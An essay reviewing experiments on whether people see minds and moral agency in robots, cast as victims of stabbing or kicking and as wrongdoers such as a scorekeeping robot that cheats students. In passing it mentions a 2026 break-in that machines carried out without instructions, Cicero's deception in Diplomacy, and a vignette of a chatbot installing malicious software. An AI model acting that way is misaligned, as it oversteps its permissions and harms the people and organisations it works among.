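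Other disagreements would remain even if a robot behaved perfectly. If it caught every falling resident and gave excellent reasons for doing so, Véliz would still deny that it valued anyone's safety, because it felt nothing. Johnson would still trace its intentions to its designers, and Sparrow would still ask how anyone could punish it. Calling a responsible robot science fiction is misleading here, because it suggests that people only have to wait for the technology.

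The ability to revise one's own goals belongs partly to both groups. Engineers could test whether a robot can drop a goal its makers gave it, but if one passed, Gudmunsen could still ask whether the change came from its designers' choices.

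## Why experiments cast robots as victims in text and pictures

Swiderska and Küster wrote that earlier researchers described robots in text and made them the targets of human action because agentive robots were lacking. That only partly explains these habits, because anyone can write about an agentive robot without having one, and people can kick a robot that isn't agentive. Both habits make more sense given the theory the researchers wanted to test, which is largely about victims.

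### Two dimensions of mind

Mind perception is when people attribute mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey of how people do this. According to The Harvard Crimson, they asked respondents to compare 13 characters, including a frog, a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot. One question was whether a five-year-old girl was more or less likely to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

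The answers varied along two dimensions. Experience is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, which includes pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. Agency is the perceived capacity to plan and act, which includes memory, self-control and telling right from wrong. Respondents rated human adults high on both. They rated dogs about as high as humans on experience but low on agency. They thought God had agency but hardly any experience, about as much as the robot and less than a dead person.

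According to *Features of moral consideration for artificial intelligences*, the survey also found that people hold something responsible if they see agency in it, and think it has a right to protection from harm if they see experience in it. People typically credit robots with moderate agency and little experience. A robot should therefore seem better suited to blame than to pity, so it is odd that so many experiments made it the victim.

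### The moral dyad

Schein and Gray (2017) open *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* with the sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." "Gish" is not a word, but readers immediately think the man did something wrong. Schein and Gray say readers are reacting to the structure of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable suffers. They call this pair the moral dyad and hold that people use it as a template for moral judgement in general.

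The template is supposed to work in both directions. People who see harm judge the act to be wrong, and people who judge an act to be wrong tend to see harm in it. Psychologists call the step from a wrong to a victim "dyadic completion". Applied to a robot, it goes roughly like this:

1. An observer sees someone deliberately treat a robot in a way that looks wrong.
2. The observer's template for a wrong includes a victim as well as a wrongdoer.
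3. A victim must be able to suffer, so the observer credits the robot with some capacity for pain.
4. Having credited it with pain, the observer credits it with more of a mind in general.

In 2009, Kurt Gray and Wegner proposed moral typecasting, the theory that people see the roles of moral agent and moral patient as opposites. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, explains that the more one party to a moral event looks like an agent, the more the other looks like a patient, whether the deed is good or bad. If a man stabs a robot, the theory predicts that observers will see him as the one who acts and the robot as the one who feels.

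Schein and Gray admit that the early claims for dyadic morality went beyond the evidence. They say most of the field preferred a rival view, that people condemn an act first and then look for harm to justify their verdict. Someone who attributes pain to a stabbed robot could be applying a moral template or justifying a verdict already reached. Experiments with robot victims can therefore show that a wrong leads people to report a victim, but they cannot easily show that a template is the reason.

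### A robot called George

To test dyadic completion, researchers need a victim whose capacity to feel is in doubt, because readers who already think the victim feels pain don't need to infer it. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) used a patient in a vegetative state, a corpse and a robot. Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot!* reports that in the stories, a corrupt nurse starves the patient, a mortician violates the corpse, and a caretaker stabs the robot.

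Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) later reused the robot story in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, which describes it in detail. The robot, George, can perform several thousand movements and has "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing happiness, surprise and fear. In one version, its caretaker, Dr Richardson, regularly re-oils George's circuits. In the other, he regularly stabs a scalpel into its sensors because he envies the man who created it.

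Readers of the stabbing version thought George was more capable of feeling pain, and they credited it with more agency and experience in general. The smallest effect Ward and colleagues reported was a Cohen's *d* of 0.38, which is conventionally between small and medium. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Accidental harm did not have the same effect, which fits the theory because an accident has no wrongdoer.

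The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* said that people had attributed "full" minds to the victims. The word "full" is misleading. Ratings rose for many capacities, including hunger, self-control and planning, but readers can raise all these ratings slightly and still think George has very little of a mind.

In a fifth experiment, Ward and colleagues found the reverse when they used conscious victims. Readers attributed less mind to these victims after seeing them harmed, which the researchers connected to dehumanisation, the denial of human qualities to other people. Both results can hold if the effect depends on how much mind the victim seemed to have beforehand. In that case, a robot that already seemed to have enough mind should seem to have less after somebody harms it. But this makes the account harder to test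 on robots, because researchers could explain a rise in readers' ratings as completing the dyad and a fall as dehumanisation. They would have to decide in advance which kind of victim a given robot is.

### Repairing a robot

If the theory is right, a good deed needs a beneficiary just as a bad deed needs a victim. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this on 129 people in Japan (median age 20), recruited through acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants. Participants read a story in which they visit a relative who owns a humanlike housework robot, HK-12, and find the chores undone and the robot moving its hands and arms meaninglessly.

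The story had four endings, in which either the reader or the relative repaired HK-12 with a screwdriver or moved it to the next room. Participants then rated HK-12 on 18 mental capacities. The researchers were most interested in pleasure, which they took to be the counterpart of a victim's pain.

Readers who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than readers who imagined moving it. The partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, was 0.14. A repair by the relative made no difference. Readers who imagined doing the repair were also more willing to grant HK-12 moral rights and more reluctant to throw it away. The repair did not make readers more reluctant to hit it with a baseball bat, probably because most people are already reluctant to hit anything with a bat.

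This evidence is weak. Each ending had only about 32 readers, and the effect on experience as a whole was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Both repair endings also mention that someone "worried about" HK-12, while the other endings do not. A reader who imagines worrying about a robot is already treating it as something that can be better or worse off, so the wording may have produced part of the effect.

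Tanibe and colleagues suggest that doing and watching had different effects because people who only read about someone else's good deed may not have imagined the scene vividly enough, and because bad events make a stronger impression than good ones. That would explain why Ward and colleagues found an effect among onlookers. If so, the result depends partly on the medium, and onlookers might respond differently if they could see the repair.

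### Two larger replications

Wieringa and colleagues suspected that George's emotional abilities had inflated the original result. They ran two preregistered online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, and wrote a second description in which George has no emotional abilities. Each participant read one version of George's description and one version of Dr Richardson's behaviour. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on average, that George can feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

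| Version of George | Treatment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emotional abilities | Re-oiled | 2.61 | 2.14 |
| With emotional abilities | Stabbed | 2.95 | 2.73 |
| Without emotional abilities | Re-oiled | 1.84 | 1.34 |
| Without emotional abilities | Stabbed | 2.09 | 1.57 |

The stabbing raised the ratings in both experiments, so the effect on pain is probably real, but it is small. The partial eta squared was 0.01 in the first experiment and 0.02 in the second, or a Cohen's *d* of very roughly 0.24 and 0.29. Every average was below the midpoint of the scale, so most readers still disagreed that George could feel pain, but a little less strongly.

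The description of the robot mattered much more than what happened to it. Describing George as having emotional abilities had effects of 0.08 and 0.14 (partial eta squared), several times those of the stabbing. A vignette can therefore considerably raise or lower a robot's apparent mind before anyone does anything to it. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, George's emotional abilities did not increase the effect of the stabbing.

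Readers strongly condemned Dr Richardson for stabbing the robot. In the first experiment, they rated the stabbing 2.33 and the re-oiling 5.14 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). They also thought a man who stabbed a robot was much less likely to help or feel for others. Readers saw a clear wrong even though they mostly denied that the robot could suffer. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the theory, which holds that every wrong needs a victim who feels it.

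In the first experiment, Dr Richardson stabbed George because he envied its creator, so readers may have seen the creator as the victim. Wieringa and colleagues anticipated this, so in the second experiment they made Dr Richardson the creator and had him stab George because he was bored with its upkeep. Readers still condemned him, with an average of 2.72. They may have been condemning his character or the destruction of something valuable, neither of which requires a robot that feels.

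The researchers also asked whether the stabbing affected George's perceived mind more generally. They divided its effect into an indirect part, which runs through the belief that George feels pain, and a direct part, which is whatever remains. In points on the seven-point scale, the results were:

- Experiment 1: 0.13 (indirect) − 0.18 (direct) = −0.05
- Experiment 2: 0.20 (indirect) − 0.21 (direct) = −0.01

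Both parts were statistically significant in each experiment, but the total was not significant in either. The negative part mainly concerned experience rather than agency. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people may humanise and dehumanise a harmed robot at the same time. Readers might deny George a mind to justify the harm, correct their first emotional reaction on reflection, or find a robot with emotions eerie and want to keep it at a distance.

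The direct part may have another explanation, because it compares readers who gave George the same pain rating. Someone who gives the re-oiled George a 3 for pain does so without any prompting from the story, and is probably inclined to attribute minds to robots in general. Someone who gives the stabbed George a 3 may have needed the stabbing to get that far, and would then tend to rate George lower than the first reader does on everything else, even if the stabbing never caused anyone to deny it a mind. The experiments cannot rule this out, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories but could not randomly assign beliefs about pain. On this explanation, the stabbing slightly changed readers' answers about pain and had little effect on their view of the rest of George's mind.

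In the first experiment, the mind ratings fell into three groups rather than two, with morality and understanding emotions forming their own group. The researchers then had the analysis produce two groups, as in the earlier literature. The original three groups suggest that readers may not regard a robot's grasp of morality as part of its ability to plan and act, which is another reason not to treat agency ratings as a measure of perceived moral agency.

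### A burn, a taser and a flower

Küster and Swiderska (2020) used computer-made portraits instead of a story in *Seeing the mind of robots*. Each of 253 participants saw one of eight images. The face was human or robotic, with or without a burn on one side, and a hand either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower.

The burn raised ratings of experience (partial eta squared = 0.03) and pain (0.04) for both kinds of face. Whether the face was human or robotic had a far larger effect (0.37 for experience). Seeing a taser rather than a flower had no reliable effect on either rating, although people who saw the flower dehumanised the recipient less on a separate scale.

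This result only partly supports the dyadic account. Harm again increased the robot's apparent mind, but malice did not, even though Ward and colleagues had found that harm had to be intentional. Küster and Swiderska point out that a kind act could also complete the dyad, so the flower and the taser might have the same effect. That is possible, but every image contained one or the other, so we can't tell from this study what people would have thought with neither. The simplest explanation is that a burned face looks as if it hurts. The burn also did not lower the ratings of the human face, although one might have expected it to, given the results for conscious victims in Ward's fifth experiment.

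### Real robots on video

In 2015, many people protested online when the engineering company Boston Dynamics released videos of its staff kicking and shoving its robots. The same year, thousands expressed sympathy for hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia. These reactions suggest that people will side with a robot even without a story about an envious scientist.

In *I saw it on YouTube!*, Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) showed 160 people one video each. Four of the five videos featured a Boston Dynamics robot, either the doglike Spot or the humanoid Atlas. In two of these, the robot displayed its abilities, and in the other two a person interfered with it, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. The fifth showed a Roomba vacuum cleaner, which the researchers left out of their analysis of harm.

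Harm had no significant main effect on perceived mind (partial eta squared 0.02). Viewers even thought Spot was more conscious when nobody was harming it. The researchers suggest that Spot impressed viewers with its unexpectedly human-like behaviour in that video, where it successfully opened a door. This is plausible, but it shows a weakness of borrowed footage, because the peaceful and violent videos also differed in what the robots did.

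Viewers' sympathy did not match their ratings of the robots' minds. They thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection when they had seen someone harm it, but did not credit it with significantly more mind. They also judged harm to Atlas somewhat more wrong than harm to Spot, though they credited Spot with more agency, experience and consciousness. Küster and colleagues take this as preliminary support for the view that a robot's moral standing depends more on how people relate to it than on the mental properties they think it has. The results may at least show that people can side with a robot without first deciding that it feels.

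The lack of a main effect is weak evidence against the harm-made mind. The researchers designed their study to detect an effect of about 0.5 on Cohen's scale. With only about 130 people watching the Boston Dynamics videos, they would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Wieringa and colleagues found.

It was also unclear whether anyone in the videos was doing wrong. The engineers were testing the robots' balance, and viewers rated the harm at 3.13 for Atlas and 3.91 for Spot, on a scale where 1 meant definitely wrong and 4 was the midpoint. On the dyadic account, people who see no wrong have no reason to infer a victim. The videos show real robots, but they lack the obvious villain found in the stories about George, whose robot is imaginary.

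### The reasons researchers give

Ward and colleagues cast the robot as a victim because they wanted to know whether harm leads people to see minds in things that seem to have none. The robot was one of three convenient examples, and their summary mentions implications for right-to-life issues but not robotics. Making the robot the attacker could not have answered their question, because the dyadic account predicts that people attribute more pain to the one who suffers the act.

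Tanibe and colleagues had a more practical reason to study robots as moral patients. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee had just recommended considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for robots, and the researchers wanted to know how people would respond to such machines. They chose a kind act partly because people are more likely to be kind to household robots than to attack them.

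Wieringa and colleagues give the clearest defence of text. They say it let them repeat the earlier experiment closely and control exactly what differed between groups. This is a good reason to use text in a replication, because if they had changed the medium and got a smaller effect, nobody could have said whether the original result was exaggerated or the new medium had caused the difference.

Küster and colleagues explain that they did not use real robots in front of live participants because doing so would have been expensive and the harm would have been difficult to make comparable across conditions. If participants had to do the harming themselves, some might also act against their conscience, which is an ethical concern even if the robot feels nothing. The researchers propose using augmented reality to place realistic virtual robots in people's own homes.

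Swiderska and Küster claimed that agentive robots did not exist. That is a reason not to use a real robot as the wrongdoer in a laboratory experiment, although a hidden operator can make a robot seem to act by itself. It does not explain why experiments cast robots as victims or use text.

### Reasons one can infer

Price probably mattered more than the researchers' stated reasons suggest. Detecting a small effect requires many participants, which gives researchers a strong incentive to use text. Wieringa and colleagues recruited 700 people for their second experiment and paid them £0.63 each, a total of £441. They needed at least 555 to have a good chance of detecting effects like those in their first experiment. Running 555 half-hour laboratory sessions would take about 35 working days, and the researchers would have to repair the robot after each stabbing.

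A robot victim also requires little engineering because it does not have to choose, understand or even move, whereas a convincing wrongdoer must at least appear to act on purpose. Even in a story, readers may find it easier to believe that a man stabbed a robot than that a robot wanted to stab a man. Researchers could avoid the question of whether a robot can have intentions by making the wrongdoer human.

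Researchers probably also cast robots as victims out of habit. After Ward and colleagues published their result, the easiest way to build on it was to change one thing at a time. Tanibe and colleagues replaced the harm with help, Wieringa and colleagues changed George's emotional abilities, and Swiderska and Küster swapped the roles. This is a sensible way to accumulate evidence, but it means that later researchers kept design choices that suited a study of corpses and vegetative patients as much as one of robots.

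### What readers and viewers have to imagine

The story describes HK-12's body only as humanlike, with hands, arms and a chest. One reader might picture a smiling plastic figure the size of a child, and another a faceless steel machine taller than its owner, so they would in effect be rating different robots. Swiderska and Küster acknowledge that they had no control over what people imagined while reading their own text vignettes, which was one reason they later used images.

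Random assignment partly solves this problem by spreading readers who imagine different robots roughly evenly across the versions of a story, so their differences alone should not make stabbing or repair appear to have an effect. Those differences still make a small effect harder to detect and leave it unclear which robots the result applies to. A story can also change how readers imagine the robot as they read. Someone who learns that a scientist envies George's creator may conclude that George is a remarkable machine.

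Wieringa and colleagues tried to limit such guessing. Their unemotional version stated that George had no emotional abilities, because they expected readers otherwise to fill the gap with ideas about robots from the media. In earlier experiments, Banks found that changing a robot's behaviour was an unreliable way to change people's reactions, because their perceptions of the behaviour mattered more than the behaviour itself. Banks then asked 442 Americans in a survey how people might treat a robot well or badly. Their answers ranged from damaging its body to worshipping it as a god.

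A writer can state a motive more precisely than a picture can show it. Readers of the story know that Dr Richardson is envious, whereas anyone who saw him at work would have to guess. But the choice of words also causes problems. Wieringa and colleagues point out that a scalpel in the sensors might interfere with what they wanted to study, since a reader could reasonably wonder whether a robot with broken sensors can detect anything.

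Pictures show what the robot looks like and how bad the injury is, whereas readers of a text, Küster and Swiderska note, might imagine the same facial wound quite differently on a robot and on a human. Their images left other things unclear, including how the burn got there. In a follow-up with 28 people, everyone recognised the taser as a weapon and nearly everyone understood the intentions. But some viewers in the main study may have thought that harm was about to happen, and others that the person with the taser had already caused the burn. The researchers also concede that the "human" face may have looked like another artificial character.

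A robot described in text or shown in a still image cannot react. A real robot could pull its arm away, cry out, or carry on as if nothing had happened, and each response would probably affect whether people thought it was in pain. Readers also have time to remind themselves that the robot is a machine. Someone standing next to it might feel sorry for it before having that thought, and a questionnaire completed afterwards might not record that feeling.

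The robot in these experiments does nothing for which anyone could blame it, and this is the most important omission for the question of moral agency. George endures the scalpel and HK-12 breaks down, while humans make all the morally important choices. The ratings may help predict whether the old man's family would object if a visitor kicked the care robot, but they are very little help in predicting whether the family would blame the robot for letting him fall.

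## Experiments with robots as wrongdoers

Swiderska and Küster made the robot the attacker to test whether people would then see more or less of a mind in it. According to moral typecasting, an attack should make a robot seem better able to plan and act, but research on dehumanisation suggests that people deny mental abilities to offenders. In six earlier experiments, readers had credited malevolent characters with less agency than benevolent or neutral ones.

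### An attack in text, pictures and animation

In Swiderska and Küster's first experiment, 125 people read about an old man who trips near a caregiver robot. In one version the robot attacks him, and in the other it fails to support him. Some stories described the robot's internal states as well as its actions, but this made no significant difference. People who read about the attack rated the robot lower on agency (partial eta squared 0.05) and consciousness (0.04) than people who read about the failure, but about the same on capacity for experience.

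The second experiment showed 112 people one of three pictures of a robot beside a falling man. The robot attacked him with a club, stretched out its arms to help him, or did nothing. The overall effect on perceived mind fell just short of statistical significance. Of the three kinds of rating, only experience differed clearly between the pictures, averaging 3.39 on a seven-point scale for the helpful robot, 2.67 for the attacker and 2.42 for the robot that did nothing.

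In the third experiment, 129 people watched an animation of either a robot or a human. The character kicked an old man in the back so that he fell, or ran towards him as he started to fall and knelt beside him. Viewers attributed less experience, agency and consciousness to the attackers than to the helpers, and the largest difference was in agency (0.16). The effect was similar for robots and humans.

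Swiderska and Küster found that people see less mind in a harmful robot than in a helpful one, and concluded that harmful robots are dehumanised in the same way as harmful people. Their results do not clearly show, however, that wrongdoing reduces the mind people see in a robot. Only the picture experiment included a robot that did nothing, and the attacker scored no lower than that robot. The helpful robot's ratings may have risen instead. Swiderska and Küster note that viewers may have read its facial expression as fear for the falling man, which would have made it seem capable of emotion. The animations had no neutral version, so it is unclear whether the kick lowered the ratings or the rescue raised them.

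The drop in agency may also reflect a sensible judgement that the robot is faulty, rather than a denial of its human qualities. On the agency scale, readers rate how well the robot can control its actions and tell right from wrong, and a caregiver that attacks its patient seems bad at both. Researchers could test this explanation with a robot that plans its attack for weeks and hides the evidence. If readers still gave it less agency than a kind robot, dehumanisation would be a better explanation.

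Viewers of the animations also thought the old man suffered more when he appeared with a human (6.09) than with a robot (5.68). Swiderska and Küster suggest that the same injury seems less serious when a robot inflicts it. But these averages include scenes in which the robot or human came to help, so they are weak evidence about injuries.

### How deliberate the attack seemed

Participants also rated the behaviour from 1 (definitely accidental) to 7 (definitely intentional). The averages differed greatly between the three experiments.

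| Medium | Harmful act | Rating | Other acts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The robot attacks the man | 2.86 | It fails to support him | 2.40 |
| Picture | The robot attacks him with a club | 5.89 | It reaches out to him | 4.71 |
| | | | It does nothing | 4.92 |
| Animation | A robot or human kicks him | 6.30 | A robot or human runs to him and kneels | 4.52 |

The text experiment was meant to compare intentional with accidental harm. But its readers thought the attack was mostly accidental, and the difference between their two ratings was not significant. They still judged the attack much more wrong than the accidental harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people see a robot that means to do harm, because most readers did not believe this robot meant to.

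The rise from 2.86 to 6.30 cannot be attributed to the medium alone. The act also changed, from an unspecified attack to a kick in the back, and the figure for the animation combines robot and human attackers, although their ratings did not differ significantly. But the medium probably did matter. Someone who doubts that robots have intentions can easily read "the robot attacked him" as a report of a malfunction, but would find it harder to see a well-aimed kick that way while watching it.

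The robot that did nothing is the closest match to the care robot that let the old man fall. People who read about it thought its failure was accidental and rated it 4.38 on a scale from extremely wrong to extremely right, slightly better than neutral. People who saw the picture thought its inaction was fairly intentional and rated it 3.59, slightly worse than neutral. The family's opinion of the care robot might therefore depend on whether they read the incident report or watched the security footage.

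### A robot that withheld a prize

Swiderska and Küster claim to have been the first to study a malevolent robot systematically. That may be true if "malevolent" means that the robot intends to do harm, but they were not the first to study a robot as a wrongdoer. Eight years earlier, in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had a physical robot cheat people out of money. In their *Coding Manual for the Study* (2013), they write that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly addressed the question of a robot's accountability. The 2012 experiment is also an exception to the habit of casting imaginary robots as victims.

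The robot was Robovie, a humanoid made by the Japanese research institute ATR. Forty undergraduates spent about 15 minutes each with it. Robovie asked them to shake hands, told them it liked bonsai trees, paid them a compliment and tried dry humour. It then kept score in a scavenger hunt, in which a student could win $20 by finding seven items in two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find all seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five. No experimenter was in the room at the time.

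According to the University of Washington, most of the students argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In 50-minute interviews, 26 of the students (65 per cent) held it at least partly to blame. They considered it less accountable than a human who did the same thing, but more accountable than a vending machine that failed to give change.

The students had actually lost a prize because of Robovie, but only imagined losing one because of a human or a vending machine. If a real loss makes people angrier than an imagined one, it should have raised the blame for Robovie. The students still blamed Robovie less than the human, so that difference is probably genuine. The comparison with the vending machine is less certain, because anger about the prize could explain some of the extra blame Robovie received.

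### The person in the other room

A researcher hidden in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movements, a method called the Wizard-of-Oz technique. Robovie was therefore a telerobot in Sullins's sense. Even the operator did not decide the score, because the script required Robovie to report five items however many the student found. If anyone wronged the students, it was the research team, but 26 students blamed Robovie, which had made no decision about their score.

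The technique suits Kahn and colleagues' question of how people respond to a robot that seems to act by itself. It let them wrong every student in the same way and keep the harm small. They also did not have to build a robot that could converse for fifteen minutes, which would have been very difficult in 2012.

But a human operator makes a robot seem more capable than it is, because the operator understands what people say and can wait for the right moment to reply. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat with Robovie may take the wrong score for a lie, but might attribute the same mistake to a fault if the robot had misheard half of what they said. Results obtained with an operator may therefore not apply to robots that run on their own software. Some participants may also suspect that a person is in control and blame that person, so experimenters need to ask about this.

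Using a hidden operator may make little difference to how people rate an artificial partner. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones, including robots, chatbots and virtual characters. Some of these studies measured qualities such as rapport and empathy in live interactions. Among them, artificial partners scored about as well as humans in the eight studies that used a hidden operator and in the four that used an autonomous system. This is mildly reassuring about the technique, although rating rapport with a partner is different from judging its guilt.

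By 2026 an experimenter could try giving Robovie's job to a general-purpose AI model, like the one that Huh and colleagues used to control a humanoid. This would remove the operator, but to study blame, the experimenter would still need the robot to wrong every participant in the same way. If she instructs it to report five items, the false score comes from her, just as it came from Kahn's team. If she lets it do the counting, it will probably be right most of the time, and its mistakes will vary.

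Researchers could instead ask people about wrongs that machines committed without instructions, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. But they can't repeat the break-in with a human culprit and randomly assign people to be victims of either the machines or the human.

### One miner or four

Live experiments are suitable only for minor wrongs, so researchers who study judgments about killing still use stories. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) describes a runaway train in a coal mine. Four miners will die unless the train is diverted onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. Depending on the version, a repairman, a repair robot or an AI system decides. Drawings show the robot as either mechanical or humanlike, but the text about it is the same.

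Earlier work found that people blame a human more for diverting the train but blame a robot more for doing nothing. In the first new experiment, with 633 participants, this pattern appeared again when the story described the decision in neutral words, but only for the mechanical robot. The figures below are average blame ratings on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible.

| Who decides | Diverts the train | Does nothing |
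|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |

People judged the humanlike robot much as they judged the human, blaming it about ten points more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz suggest that a mechanical body makes people think of a rational machine that feels no guilt, which makes it more acceptable to them for the machine to sacrifice one person to save four.

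The evidence for an effect of appearance is weak. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant, and a second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the pattern. In a third, with 423 people, the difference between the human and the mechanical robot was again in the expected direction but was only marginal in the illustrated version. Malle and Scheutz report the failed replication but consider the effect real, though small.

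Their most useful result for the question of moral agency may come from participants' explanations of their ratings. Across the three experiments, between 23 and 36 per cent rejected the machine as a target of blame, often by setting the slider to zero, but only 12 to 17 per cent refused to judge whether its action was morally wrong. Some people apparently think a machine can do something wrong without being to blame for it, which resembles Semler's distinction between agents whose acts can be wrong and agents whom others can hold responsible. The average blame rating for a robot is therefore hard to interpret, because it combines ratings from people who blame the robot a little with ratings from people who think blaming it makes no sense.

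Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans for the same harm. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) cites two of them. In Hong's study of 248 people, participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. In Stuart and Kneer's study of 513 people, participants blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human culprit after a bad outcome. The results might differ because a human culprit is easier to find for a decision that a company could have reviewed than for a crash that took a second, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

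### Watching a robot and meeting one

Another robot, called Ray, did wrong only in what it said. In an online experiment, 402 Americans watched videos in which a narrator put moral dilemmas to Ray and it explained what it would do. Some heard only answers that upheld principles such as fairness and loyalty, and others heard only answers that violated them. For comparison, some participants watched a woman, also called Ray, give the same answers. In a laboratory version, 92 people read the dilemmas aloud to the robot or the woman in person. Here too, a hidden controller operated the robot.

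Participants generally judged bad answers to be bad whether they came from the robot or the woman. Online, they held Ray about equally responsible for good and bad answers. In person, they held Ray more responsible for violating a principle than for upholding it, except for loyalty.

The robot's presence in the room may not be why it seemed more answerable in the laboratory, because the laboratory and online studies differed in other ways that might have affected the result. The laboratory volunteers came from one city, whereas the online sample roughly represented the country. The volunteers could also talk to Ray, and a researcher sat with them. The robot was too big to keep moving, so the early volunteers met the robot and the later ones met the woman, rather than being assigned at random.

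Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast when they combined other studies. People attributed less responsibility to artificial partners than to human ones, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.51 (a measure nearly the same as Cohen's *d*). The gap was −0.63 in nine online studies, where people only imagined the interaction. In three laboratory studies with real interactions, it was −0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between −0.59 and 0.21. People may hold imagined robots less responsible than real ones, but three laboratory studies are too few to establish this.

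The gap in agency, the capacity to act intentionally, was larger, at −0.71. It was −1.25 in face-to-face interactions and −0.37 when people communicated through a computer, perhaps because seeing a robot's body reminds people that it is a machine. If people judged a robot's responsibility by its agency, one might expect the responsibility gap to be wide in person too. The figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is only weak evidence that people do not reason this way.

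### Cars, chatbots and crabs

The newest surveys cover real products. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant saw half of the 26, each with a picture and a short description. The moral agency score was the average of two ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, of how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

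An adult human scored 94 and a plate scored 9. The Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest among the AI systems at 23, about level with a crab. ChatGPT was about level with a cat. A Tesla Full Self-Driving car scored highest among the AI systems at 55, close to a chimpanzee but well below a corporation.

These scores do not rise with the machines' independence. Participants read a description of the Tesla that mentioned human supervision, and one of the Roomba in which it cleans without human help. The scores also do not simply rise with perceived planning and self-control. Participants rated Cicero, a program that negotiates and deceives in the board game Diplomacy, highest on those abilities, but its moral agency score was relatively low. The Tesla may have come first because it can kill someone. A participant asked how wrong it would be for a car to harm a person might judge how bad the harm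 would be rather than whether the car can do wrong.

Manoli and colleagues asked whether one machine's wrongdoing affects people's opinion of other machines. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for late work, and many of its colleagues are scolded for poor performance. In the other, it installs ordinary software. The malicious act raised people's expectation that chatbot assistants in general would behave immorally from 2.74 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. For human assistants in general, the expectation rose from 2.67 to 3.49, an increase that was not reliably smaller.

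In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal, and participants judged AIs in general and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct still harmed the reputation of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not harm the reputation of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. Some of it may be reasonable, because two chatbots, unlike two people, can run on the same model and share its faults. Extending the suspicion to every AI system is less reasonable.

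The experiments' measure of "negative moral agency" is how likely people think an assistant is to do bad things, such as breaking the law after someone in authority has forbidden it. People can expect bad behaviour from something without holding it responsible, as they do with a dog that bites, so the experiments provide more evidence about distrust than about blame.

In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) draw on 36 studies and conclude that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. They find that these perceptions may depend on how humanlike the machine looks and behaves, how the study presents it, the participants' ages and culture, and the setting, such as the military. They note that researchers have only recently developed a direct measure of perceived moral agency and have seldom used it, so the review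 often relies on indirect signs such as blame.

"Partial" could mean that most people think machines have some moral agency, or that some people think they have a lot and others think they have none. Many of Malle and Scheutz's participants thought machines had none. The difference would matter to a care home, which might prepare for families who all blame the robot a little, then meet some who are furious with it and others who find the idea of blaming it absurd.

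This kind of research still uses text. O'Reilly's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robots as Moral Agents*, uses written stories to examine whether good or bad consequences change how people judge a robot's intentions and responsibility. Given the ratings of 2.86 and 6.30, such studies would be worth repeating with video.

### Why blame does not prove blameworthiness

None of these experiments tested whether a robot was a moral agent. One might still argue that if most people blame a robot, it is probably to blame, much as agreement among many witnesses is evidence of what happened.

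The Robovie experiment shows that people can be wrong to blame a robot. Most of the students blamed Robovie for the score, but the robot had not chosen it. People make similar mistakes about humans. Manoli and colleagues describe research by Uhlmann and others in which people held a criminal's biological relatives morally responsible for the crime. Judgments of blame are useful evidence when the people making them could see what happened, but the students could not see Robovie's operator, and people who rate a chatbot from two sentences know little about how it works.

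The ratings are also affected by things that have no bearing on whether someone is a moral agent. Viewers of Swiderska and Küster's animations attributed less agency and consciousness to a human who kicked an old man than to one who ran to help him. But kicking someone does not make a person less conscious, and the kicker can presumably remember events and communicate just as well. If disapproval can lower people's estimate of a human mind, a kind of mind they know well, their estimates of a robot's mind are a poor guide to what the robot can do.

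People's refusal to blame a machine doesn't prove that it isn't a moral agent, either. If the participants who set Malle and Scheutz's slider to zero were right, it is because of the reasons they gave, such as that the programmers were responsible. Sparrow and his critics dispute whether programmers are responsible for what a learning machine does, and counting the people on each side will not settle that question.

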